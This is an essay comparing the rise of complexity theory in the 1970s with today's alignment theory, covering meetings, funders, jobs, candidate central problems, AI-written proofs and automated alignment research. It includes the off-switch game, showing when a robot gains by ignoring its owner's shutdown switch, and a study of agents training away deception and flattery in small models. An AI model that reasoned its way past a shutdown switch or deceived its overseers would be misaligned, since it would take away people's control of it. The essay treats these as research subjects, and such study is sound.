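The political scientists of 2012 missed one meeting out of many. The association sent them the printed program, and they could attend another meeting a few months later, post drafts online and email strangers. American theorists in 1970 had two general meetings a year and no email. The first regular meeting in a subject probably has a far larger effect than an extra meeting in a subject that already has dozens, so the 18 percent figure may greatly understate the value of STOC.

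STOC was also much smaller than the APSA meeting. Any two people on an APSA program had about six chances in 100,000 of later writing together, because thousands attended and few shared a subject. STOC had 23 papers in 1971, and a newcomer could reasonably hope to talk to everyone who mattered to him. STOC also selected its papers competitively and published them, whereas the APSA papers were mostly unpublished drafts. Cancelling the May 1971 meeting in Ohio would have stopped Cook's talk without removing his paper from the proceedings, so even an exact copy of the APSA study would miss part of the conference's effect.

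The NIH's results for grants don't transfer well to theory, because theoretical research cost much less. At the NIH's rate of one extra paper for $1.7 million, the NSF's whole theory budget for 1973, worth $6.1 million in 1996 dollars, would have produced three or four extra papers. That is implausibly low for people who needed only paper, time and train fare. A biologist's grant pays for a laboratory, and a biologist who narrowly misses a grant can apply to other agencies and foundations, while theorists had almost nowhere else to apply.

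Comparisons between grant winners and losers also miss benefits that both groups share. If an NSF theory program persuades deans that the subject is respectable, a theorist without a grant benefits as much as one with a grant, so comparing the two does not reveal the benefit. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry from 1990 to 2009, distinguishes the effect of one grant on one scientist from the effect of a field's total funding. The growth of theory depends on the effect of total funding, which is harder to measure because a whole field has no natural comparison group.

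Most of these differences suggest that institutions did more for theoretical computer science in the 1970s than the estimates imply. But larger effects would also have helped automata theory, unless the institutions favored complexity theory. They may have favored it to some degree once STOC's editors and the NSF's reviewers had lost interest in automata. None of these studies measures what happens when the people who allocate places and money change their minds about a subject.

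## Venues, posts and money in alignment theory today

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on when an AI system will reliably do what its designers or users intend. The field is small and new, as complexity theory was around 1970, and some of its open questions are problems in complexity theory. By October 2026 it had yearly meetings, courses and several wealthy funders, but no established journal and few, if any, permanent university posts of its own.

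### What alignment theorists study

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large number of numerical weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Its makers can test it on many inputs but not all. Alignment theorists look for statements that would also hold for untested inputs.

One problem in alignment theory needs only ideas that complexity theorists already had in 1972. For example, a network might read 20 bits and output 10 numbers, and an input is bad if it makes all 10 numbers negative. If the weights are random and each number is negative about half the time, about one input in 1,024 is bad. There are about a million possible inputs, so roughly a thousand should be bad. A network with no bad inputs would be a remarkable coincidence unless some structure in its weights prevented them.

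Anyone can prove that a network has a bad input by showing one. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, conjectured that when a network has no bad inputs, there is also a short proof of this that can be checked quickly, or at least one that rules out chance with about 99 percent confidence. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin, who described the problem in an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, is skeptical. He suspects that a network may lack bad inputs for reasons too complicated for anyone to understand.

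Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks basic definitions and theorems about goal-directed agents, whether or not they are built from neural networks. Its topics include decision theory (how an agent should choose), logical induction (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims) and bounded optimality (the best an agent can do with limited computing power). Some researchers also study AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, so it cannot run on a real computer.

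### Yearly meetings

Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, runs two regular meetings that deal mainly with theory. The larger one, ILIAD, began in Berkeley in August 2024 with free tickets and room for more than 100 people, according to *Announcing ILIAD*. It covered agent foundations and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how networks learn. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* also gives a size of over 100 for the third ILIAD, held on 3–7 August 2026. The smaller meeting, Agent Foundations, also reached its third year in 2026. Iliad planned that year's meeting for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*.

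Theorists also attend the general alignment workshops that the non-profit FAR.AI runs in several countries. FAR.AI reports attendance at two of these in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

| Meeting | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations, March 2026 | about 35 planned | people doing mathematical research on agency |
| ILIAD, August 2026 | over 100 planned | people working on alignment with a mathematical focus |
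| Seoul workshop, July 2026 | nearly 200 | people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups |
| San Diego workshop, late 2025 | over 300 | researchers on all kinds of AI safety |

There are a few dozen alignment theorists by a strict definition and somewhat more than a hundred by a looser one. Both figures miss theorists who did not attend ILIAD and include some visitors from other subjects. For comparison, the first STOC had 40 authors across all of theoretical computer science, each with an accepted paper, whereas people can attend ILIAD without having written anything.

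ILIAD's participants propose and lead many sessions. This suits people who want to discuss unfinished ideas, but it gives hiring committees no list of selected papers to consult. The organizers have published some reviewed papers as *Proceedings of ILIAD*, but on a much smaller scale than FOCS or STOC.

Formal publication is easier to get at artificial intelligence conferences. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a special track on alignment at its conference in Singapore in January 2026 and published the track's papers in a separate volume (AAAI 2026). The track is open to all alignment research, so it includes both theorists and experimenters. At FAR.AI's London meeting in March, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*).

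The older theory conferences have begun to include alignment in their workshops. STOC's *Workshops* lists seven for the June 2026 conference in Salt Lake City, two of them about AI models. The organizers of one complained in STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* that recent progress in AI had largely ignored the foundations that theorists had developed. Their questions included how to trace a model's behavior to its training data and how to align AI systems with the diverse preferences of society. A week later, the Conference on Learning Theory held a workshop in San Diego whose listed subjects included AI safety, according to a notice that Dughmi (2026), in *Learning in an Agentic World*, forwarded to theorists at the University of Southern California.

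Workshops of this kind usually consist of invited talks, so they add few refereed papers, but they reach people who already know how to prove theorems. In the 1970s, complexity theory went beyond this and made up nearly half the main program at FOCS and STOC within four years of Cook's paper. Counting the alignment papers in STOC's main program each year, using a fixed rule for what qualifies, would show whether a similar shift has begun.

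### The Alignment Forum and a planned journal

Alignment researchers chose early on to do without a journal, and in 2018 they opened the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work. Its builders explained that two decades earlier they might have worked on a conference or a journal, but that a forum allowed faster and more comprehensive review (quoted in Pablo's 2022 encyclopedia entry).

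Other researchers have since decided that the forum is not enough. *An Alignment Journal* announced a refereed journal for foundational work and asked for authors, reviewers and editors. The founders plan to pay reviewers, publish their names and have a reviewer write an abstract summarizing each paper's contribution. In a follow-up post from April 2026, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, they argued that online review is fast but uneven, and that only the most popular work gets close attention from experts. Universities regard such reviewing as informal, so experts get little credit for it. Workshops, in their view, filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to show an employer. The journal was still in preparation that spring.

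A journal would help alignment theory more with careers than with spreading results. The forum already spreads results faster than any journal or conference did in the 1970s, but its posts do not count as formal publications. FOCS and STOC served both purposes because their proceedings were quick and selective.

Peer review might not improve the work itself. An earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, drew a reply from a reader with several refereed physics papers, who said the only useful comment he had ever received from a referee pointed out a typo. His experience was probably worse than average. But a seminar found a gap in Makanin's proof after a journal had accepted it, which suggests that long discussion among specialists can catch more than a referee does.

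### Professors, students and short courses

Most of the professors who work on alignment theory seem to hold posts that universities created for other subjects. Aaronson spent about 25 years on quantum computing, took a two-year leave at OpenAI to work on alignment, and then started a group at Texas. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supports alignment work by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. None of these people needed an alignment post, because tenure lets them change subject without risk. But when they retire, their universities don't have to replace them with other alignment theorists.

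In 1965, Cornell's new computer science department could hire people specifically as theorists, because it needed them to teach its theory courses. A department that wants an alignment theorist today would probably have to hire that person as a specialist in complexity, machine learning or perhaps economics, and the candidate would need a record in that subject.

The NSF makes such a hire easier by supporting related work. In February 2025, grant holders from its program on safe learning-enabled systems met other safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), calls for new theory as well as new methods and tools. The NSF also leads fewer than 30 national institutes for AI research, including one at UT Austin on the foundations of machine learning, according to the university's *UT Expands Research on AI to Support Breakthroughs in Science*.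 An alignment theorist could apply to either program, but would have to present the work as safety engineering or machine learning. Theorists of computing had to do much the same when the NSF funded their subject from its mathematics budget.

Texas has the clearest example of a doctoral program. In late 2025 Aaronson invited applications from students who wanted to work on theory and alignment, and from postdoctoral researchers for two-year fellowships starting in fall 2026. He also asked other alignment researchers to send him problems, so that the group could act as a "theory consulting shop". Good Ventures, which makes grants on the advice of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, lists a further $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at the same university under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. Texas may be becoming for alignment theory what Cornell was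 for complexity, though the work there depends on temporary grants.

Elsewhere, universities are adding courses faster than degrees. Princeton's *COS 598A* is an advanced seminar on AI safety in which students debate papers in panels for 35 percent of their grade. It covers topics from training methods to governance, so theory is at most a small part of it.

Iliad runs a full-time, month-long course for theorists every second month. It is for students with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. About 20 people helped write them for the April 2026 group. Hopcroft believed that the lack of a textbook had kept newcomers out of automata theory, and these notes could lower the same barrier to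 alignment theory.

Iliad is starting three additional groups of fellows before the end of 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel argues that little time remains before AI becomes far more powerful, so the sooner new people join the field, the better. A month of study is no substitute for a doctorate, but a student who begins a six-year doctorate this fall would finish in 2032. Anyone who expects the decisive period to come before then has a good reason to prefer short courses. If that expectation is wrong, the field will have trained many people, but few of them thoroughly.

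### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has sought out complexity theorists more openly than any other funder. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant program with an initial £15 million (about $20 million). Its advisory board included Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern complexity-based cryptography, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) that a core aim was "boosting the number of experts in complexity theory" and several other areas who work on safety. He was inviting specialists in formal proof to a closed meeting in London that October, with help toward their travel.

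The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out nine groups of problems for complexity theorists to work on, one of which includes Christiano's conjecture. The largest group concerns debate, a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge finds more truthful and useful, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

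Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a similar situation, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. They proved that a verifier who can ask questions can confirm a wide range of claims, far more, as far as anyone knows, than one who only reads a written proof. According to Aaronson, this research most excited OpenAI's alignment team when it recruited him in 2022. He adds that such theorems start from a precise mathematical statement, and nobody has one for the claim that an AI system will do what people want.

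In a newer version, one system breaks its argument into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The existing proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an exponential-time method. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this is probably unavoidable and asks theorists to prove it or find a counterexample. It also asks whether theorists can tighten the bound on the computation the estimator needs. A doctoral student in complexity could start on either question without first learning how to train a neural network.

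The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and asked 101 applicants for full proposals, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In February 2026 it announced 60 awards worth £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. About one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with about four in five in one unusually generous year of the NSF's theory program. The projects come from fields including mathematics and cognitive science, and the three that the Institute describes at length concern an AI system designed for safety, the economics of incentives and a new training method. Sorting the Institute's published list of winners by method would show how many of the projects are theory.

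The UK AI Security Institute has been less consistent about future funding. In February it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer, and it repeated this in March in *Our priority research areas*. By August it stated in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programs. This matters more to a theorist than to an engineer with a one-year project, since a professor who takes on a doctoral student has to plan funding for about six years.

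### Coefficient Giving and other private funders

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety for longer than the Alignment Project has. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* projected spending roughly $40 million on technical work over five months in 2025. The call covered 21 research areas, two of them clearly theoretical. Both appear under the heading "Trust from first principles" in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. One is the study of why trained networks favor some solutions over others. The other is using a network's internal workings to estimate the chance of rare misbehavior, which is close to ARC's research.

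Those two areas would have received about $4 million if the funder had spread its money evenly over all 21, but it did not intend to. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* marks the areas that staff were especially eager to fund with a star and those that had to meet a high standard with a dagger. Adrion recalled that in the mid-1970s the NSF's theory program followed what good researchers wanted to do, whereas Coefficient Giving told applicants in advance which subjects it preferred. Private money can therefore move a field faster than the NSF's did, toward theory or away from it.

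Coefficient Giving was preparing for further grants in 2026. Trainees who joined its safety team through MATS, a mentoring program for new researchers, were to look for projects worth funding and help write a future call for proposals, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also invited proposals on trustworthy AI, due in May. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two funding tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. Theorists could apply, but the call was for research on current AI systems and reserved no money for theory.

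None of these funders has an equivalent of the NSF's theory program, which had its own budget and director and accepted proposals every year. Coefficient Giving provides steady funding, but theory is a small part of its broad program. The UK AI Security Institute asked specifically for theorists but has not said when it will do so again.

### Money per researcher in 1973 and now

The NSF's 1973 theory budget was $6.1 million in 1996 dollars, or about $12.5 million in today's dollars. It supported perhaps 50 to 100 professors.

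No comparable total exists for alignment theory because no funder reports theory separately, but one can compare individual grants. Good Ventures lists the grant behind Aaronson's group as $1,650,000 over three years, for work on AI safety and computational complexity theory. For the Alignment Project, the table uses the exchange rate at the programme's launch and assumes that an average project lasts two years, since the Institute does not give a length.

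| | NSF theory program, 1973 | Aaronson's group at Texas | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, in today's dollars | $12.5 million a year | $1.65 million over three years | about $36 million, once |
| Recipients | 50 to 100 professors | one professor and his group | 60 projects |
| Each recipient per year | $125,000 to $250,000 | $550,000 | about $300,000 |
| Who counts as a theorist | professors in theory, then including program semantics and numerical computing | researchers in complexity theory applied to AI safety | anyone with a suitable project, in any discipline |

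The Texas grant is worth two to four times as much a year as a typical theory grant in 1973, but it has to support more people. The 1973 NSF grant, shared between a professor and one student, came to between $60,000 and $125,000 a person. If the Texas group consists of Aaronson and four students or postdoctoral researchers, it has $110,000 a person. The two grants are then about equal per person, and the main difference is the size of the group they support.

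The Alignment Project's first round would have paid for nearly three years of the whole 1973 theory program. If only a third of the money went to theory, that share would have covered about one year. Given how few alignment theorists there are, neither figure is a sign that the subject is short of money now.

### Jobs outside the universities

Alignment theorists have several kinds of employer outside universities, and the posts are mostly new or short. According to a note from ARC researcher Eric Neyman, which Aaronson passed on, ARC was looking for visiting researchers for ten weeks and intended to offer full-time posts to those who fitted in. Researcher Matt Dellago's LessWrong page has notices for two other new groups. AIXI Labs plans to study the ideal agent AIXI and develop safeguards from the theory. Principia, a London group under Andrew Saxe, wanted two or three fellows to work on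 theoretical models of how neural networks learn.

| Position | Length |
|---|---|
| Iliad's intensive course | one month |
| Visiting researcher at ARC | ten weeks, with a chance of a full-time post |
| Fellow at Principia | six months, with a possible extension |
| Postdoctoral fellow at Texas | two years |

The UK AI Security Institute offers something closer to an ordinary career. It employs more than 100 technical staff, though only some work on alignment and fewer still on theory. One of them, Simon Marshall, has a doctorate in quantum computing from Leiden and now works mainly on applying complexity theory to alignment, especially to debate. According to *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team intends to do its own research in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory and to fund research by others in these fields. It is unusual for a government body to both employ theorists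 and give grants. The nearest parallel in the 1970s, the NSF, funded research but did none itself.

Private employers have been less dependable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that did much to establish agent foundations as a subject, shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2024 and parted with its agent foundations team. OpenAI recruited Aaronson for its Superalignment team, which has since been disbanded. Agent foundations researchers who lose their employer have fewer places to go than Hartmanis had when he left General Electric for Cornell, because few university departments teach the subject.

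### The conditions side by side

"Partly met" in the table means that alignment theory has something that serves the purpose, but only for some of its researchers or for a limited time.

| Condition | Theory of computing in the 1970s | Alignment theory, October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular refereed meeting with proceedings | FOCS and STOC every year | two yearly meetings with few refereed papers; a refereed alignment track at AAAI | partly met |
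| Society | SIGACT; a European association from 1972 | Iliad, which organizes meetings and courses | partly met |
| Journal | three by 1975 | one in preparation in April 2026 | absent |
| Permanent university posts | departments hired theorists to teach theory | professors of other subjects take up alignment | partly met |
| Doctoral training and courses | doctoral programs and textbooks | a group at Texas; month-long courses | partly met |
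| Steady funder with a theory program | NSF, from about 1970 | steady funding without a theory program; a theory call without a fixed schedule | partly met |
| Jobs for graduates | many unfilled faculty posts; industrial laboratories | a government institute; small non-profits with short terms | partly met |

The verdict on university posts is the most debatable. No department seems to have created a permanent post for alignment theory as such, so on a strict reading the condition is absent, but it could be counted as met because a tenured complexity theorist can work on debate protocols for the rest of a career. The same question arises for the early complexity theorists, some of whom held posts in mathematics. Cook's experience at Berkeley shows how insecure a post could be when colleagues did not value the subject.

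### Where alignment theory is better placed

Alignment theory can recruit from theoretical computer science, which is now a mature field. Hartmanis had trouble finding anyone to hire at Cornell, whereas the UK AI Security Institute could state its problems in terms of interactive proofs and expect hundreds of people to understand them. Marshall moved from quantum computing straight into a full-time alignment post, and Aaronson kept working on quantum computing alongside alignment. Scientists usually give up a lot when they change subject, as Myers found, but theorists whose tools already fit the new problems give up less.

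Alignment theory also has more sources of money than theoretical computer science had when it depended on the NSF. The UK AI Security Institute names 16 backers of the Alignment Project, including itself, Canadian and Australian government bodies, philanthropies and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. If one backer withdraws, the others can continue, but they may withdraw together because several are AI companies whose budgets depend on the same market.

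Companies also have a more direct interest in theory now than they did in the 1970s. IBM and Bell Laboratories funded complexity theory in the hope that some of it would prove useful, but their computers worked without it. AI companies sell systems they cannot fully predict, so a good theory of when those systems fail would help them immediately. Theoretical results can also reach products quickly. While at OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to mark a language model's text so that anyone with a secret key could later recognize it, without lowering the quality of the writing. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind adopted a very similar one for its Gemini models.

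Distance also matters less than it did in the 1970s. An alignment theorist can post a proof on the Alignment Forum and get objections from another continent the same day. Applicants from 42 countries heard about the Alignment Project within months of its launch, whereas Cook's theorem was slow to reach the Soviet Union.

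## Does alignment theory lack institutions or a central result?

Alignment theory has advantages in money and communication over the theoretical computer science of the 1970s, but it has produced no result that draws in newcomers as Cook's and Karp's did. Some researchers blame the lack of a central problem, and others blame the lack of jobs, referees and students. A third group thinks the 1970s are a poor guide, either because AI is advancing faster than anyone can build a field or because AI systems will soon prove the theorems themselves.

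### No counterpart to NP-completeness

Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that people in a subject do not yet share concepts, methods and standards for a good answer. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, the research group Dovetail applies the term to agent foundations, but adds that researchers there agree on a cluster of problems. Many of Dovetail's projects are therefore searches for definitions.

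It is hard to enter a field by proposing definitions. In 1973 a student could choose a scheduling problem, reduce a known NP-complete problem to it, and within months have a result that any theorist could check. A student who proposes a definition of agency has no comparable result, because nobody can refute the definition and a reader who prefers another one has no reason to build on it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth once hoped that the field would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks researchers gather around problems on which they can make visible progress and avoid the ones that would decide whether a very capable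 AI is safe. If he is right, more money would not help much, since new researchers would work on the same problems.

His critics answer that tractable work often turns out to matter. Some language researchers used to insist that neural networks learned only the surface of language, but the networks went on to translate and converse. The reply is only partly persuasive, because nobody can yet test whether a method controls a system more capable than its testers, the way anyone could test a translation. Alignment researchers could therefore be wrong for longer without finding out.

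The number of papers on computer programs at FOCS and STOC tripled between 1969 and 1979 without a central theorem, which also weakens the claim that a field needs one to grow. The lack of a counterpart to NP-completeness may explain why alignment theory has not grown as complexity theory did, but not why it could not grow as program semantics did.

Choosing a central problem too early could also do harm. To state a precise problem in alignment, researchers have to specify what kind of AI people will build and what counts as good behavior, and a mistake about either could lead able people to work on the wrong question for years. Karp took a much smaller risk, because the traveling salesman problem is the same on every computer.

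### Candidates for a central problem

In *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, Aaronson lists several areas where he thinks theorists can contribute. They include watermarking AI-written text, which he worked on at OpenAI, and Christiano's conjecture about networks without bad inputs. He also mentions short digests of the training process that would help people interpret the trained network, and guarantees about how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

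Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania chose different topics for the graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which began in late August. The five topics come largely from economics, game theory and learning theory. They include Arrow's theorem, which rules out any perfect way to combine people's rankings of three or more options and so limits what training on many people's feedback can achieve. The readings go back to a 1955 paper on welfare by the economist John Harsanyi. Students learn how several older sets of methods apply to AI, but no single technique connects the topics.

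The off-switch game, one of Roth's topics, shows both the appeal and the weakness of such models. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits, and its owner knows the true value and stops only bad actions, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner control the switch, because it is unsure what the owner wants.

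The conclusion depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. Ignoring the switch is worth 2, so the robot does better to ignore it when q is below 0.6. Anyone can check this arithmetic and extend the model, for example to two owners who disagree. But a trained network does not come with a list of probabilities and payoffs, so an engineer cannot easily tell whether the result applies to it.

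The table compares the main candidates. The entries in the last two columns are judgments.

| Candidate | What a newcomer could add in months | What has kept it from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's conjecture | a special case or a counterexample | settling it would not settle a list of other problems |
| Debate between AI systems | a tighter bound or a new set of rules | theorems need a precise claim to debate |
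| Off-switch game and similar models | a version with other assumptions | real networks have no explicit payoffs |
| Definitions of agency | another definition | no shared test of which is better |
| Watermarking | a mark that better survives editing | it identifies AI text but does not make AI behave well |

None of these has anything like a reduction, which was often easy for a student to find and permanently linked two problems. An equivalent in alignment might be a proof that any method for predicting a network's rare misbehavior would also yield a method for detecting its lies, and vice versa. A few such proofs would show that certain alignment problems are either all solvable or all unsolvable, and students could then look for more.

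### Support that came and support that ended

The case for institutions is that some people with good ideas cannot find paid time to pursue them. The UK AI Security Institute could fund only about one in 13 of the applicants to its Alignment Project, though we can't tell from this how many of the others had good ideas.

The best-documented case of new support is Aaronson's group at Texas. *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* announced his grant from Open Philanthropy in 2025, when he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on the subject. By October 2026 his university had a new course on alignment theory, which Aaronson (2026) mentions on his blog. So training expanded soon after the grant. It is too early to judge the group's theorems, since a student who started with the grant would still be years from a doctorate.

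But interest came before the money. Aaronson says he followed his former student Christiano, who had left quantum computing for AI safety years earlier. Martin Hellman had his ideas about codes before he persuaded the NSF to fund them. In both cases, a grant then allowed a group to work on what had interested one person.

Money can also attract people who would rather do something else. In the same announcement, Aaronson wrote that the NSF had reportedly just halved its graduate fellowships, and that he did not know whether he could still get grants for quantum complexity theory. Students short of funding have a practical reason to try alignment. One of his readers worried that theorists were choosing problems to look important, and asked why proofs should help more than engineering. Aaronson answered that theory had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding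 out whether it could help with alignment.

Alignment theory has also lost support abruptly, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI each gave up a team. Work continued after both losses. The Agent Foundations meeting still took place in 2026, and Aaronson carried on at Texas. But the meeting is so small that it could have continued even if output had fallen sharply. Counting what the institute's former theorists published in the two years before they lost their posts and the two years after would show how much the institute had been contributing.

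The institute's record is also some evidence against the idea that research posts are enough. It paid theorists for well over a decade, and at least one result of that work, logical induction, has a precise criterion of success and an algorithm that meets it. Outsiders could check the proof, but few built on it. The institute did not grant doctorates, though, so it could not produce a generation of students as Cornell did. Its record is therefore consistent with either explanation.

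### Is there time to build a field?

Fourteen years passed between Hartmanis and Stearns's paper and Garey and Johnson's book. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic (2026) notes that the most advanced models now contribute to building their successors, and asks how alignment research can keep up. If AI becomes far more powerful within a few years, an alignment theory that also takes fourteen years, and so matures in 2040, will come too late. On this view, the few people who understand the subject should work on whatever could help soon rather than on training professors.

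The argument, like the choice between short courses and doctorates, depends on a forecast. A funder who thinks both an early and a late date are possible would pay for both quick projects and long training, in proportions that depend on how likely each date is.

Some people doubt that alignment needs much theory. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. But the article describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved.

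Aaronson credits the best answer to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who gave it while recruiting him in 2022. Engineers improving a product can be satisfied that a method worked when they tried it. In safety, one failure might be serious and the dangerous cases may not appear in tests, so people have reason to care about what they can prove. This makes a proof worth having, but it does not show that anyone can get one for a real system.

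### The mathematics that OpenAI's model produced

AI systems might prove alignment theory's theorems before the field has trained people to prove them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results that each settled, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it judged significant into 372 families, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish.

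In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) sorts the collection by subject and lists 40 families in theoretical computer science. One deals with scheduling jobs on three identical machines, probably a problem that Garey and Johnson's book listed as open in 1979. Others concern finite automata and regular languages, which most theorists stopped working on in the early 1970s. A model can evidently contribute to a subject with few active researchers, which supports the view that AI could make up for a shortage of people.

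The most famous claim is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Since Johnson's work on packing boxes, theorists have asked how close a fast method can come to the best answer for many NP-hard problems. If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique, is NP-hard for a large group of these problems. Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

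A proof that nobody understands is of limited use to a field. Moshkovitz could not follow the paper without help from an AI system and found many of its citations irrelevant. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but Aaronson wrote a day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions. It attributes its smaller total to the withdrawal of three manuscripts on October 7, after someone found a sign error. OpenAI revised 14 others.

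Outsiders also don't know exactly how the model worked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. This doubt is about the method, not the proofs, whose correctness doesn't depend on who or what found them.

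None of Fortnow's 40 headings names alignment, debate or neural networks. This is probably because OpenAI gave the model problems that mathematicians already recognized as open, though it could also mean that the model fails at problems in those areas. Aaronson observes that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same position as his wife. Few alignment problems are stated that crisply. If AI can settle almost any well-posed question, the scarce skill is posing the right one, and alignment theory is weakest at that.

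Referees also become more important when proofs are easier to produce. On October 26 OpenAI claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that satisfiability takes exponential time even with only three literals per clause. The claimed method is faster than exponential but not polynomial, so P versus NP would remain open. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999, are leading the review with Ryan Williams, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Few people are as qualified to review it. Alignment theory has nobody in quite that position, because it has no hypothesis that a whole community has used for 27 years.

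OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone before an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could appear. Spending four years of a doctorate on a famous, clearly stated problem is now risky, which might make a subject with few such problems more attractive.

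### Automated alignment researchers

In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of alignment failure to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score.

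The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method closed on each of three to five tests. If the untrained model scored 0.5 and the trained one 0.9, the method closed 0.4 of a 0.5 gap, or 80 percent. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60 percent. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

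For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic.

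The comparison with humans was uneven because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. A comparison between agents is more informative. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so experienced researchers' ideas added nothing measurable for problems of this kind.

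All ten problems had a numerical test, and none called for a theorem. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out tasks where people cannot easily judge success, such as supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisor or finding information a model has but does not reveal. They cite an argument that automating such tasks could be dangerous because mistakes would go unnoticed. Debate and much other alignment theory address these tasks.

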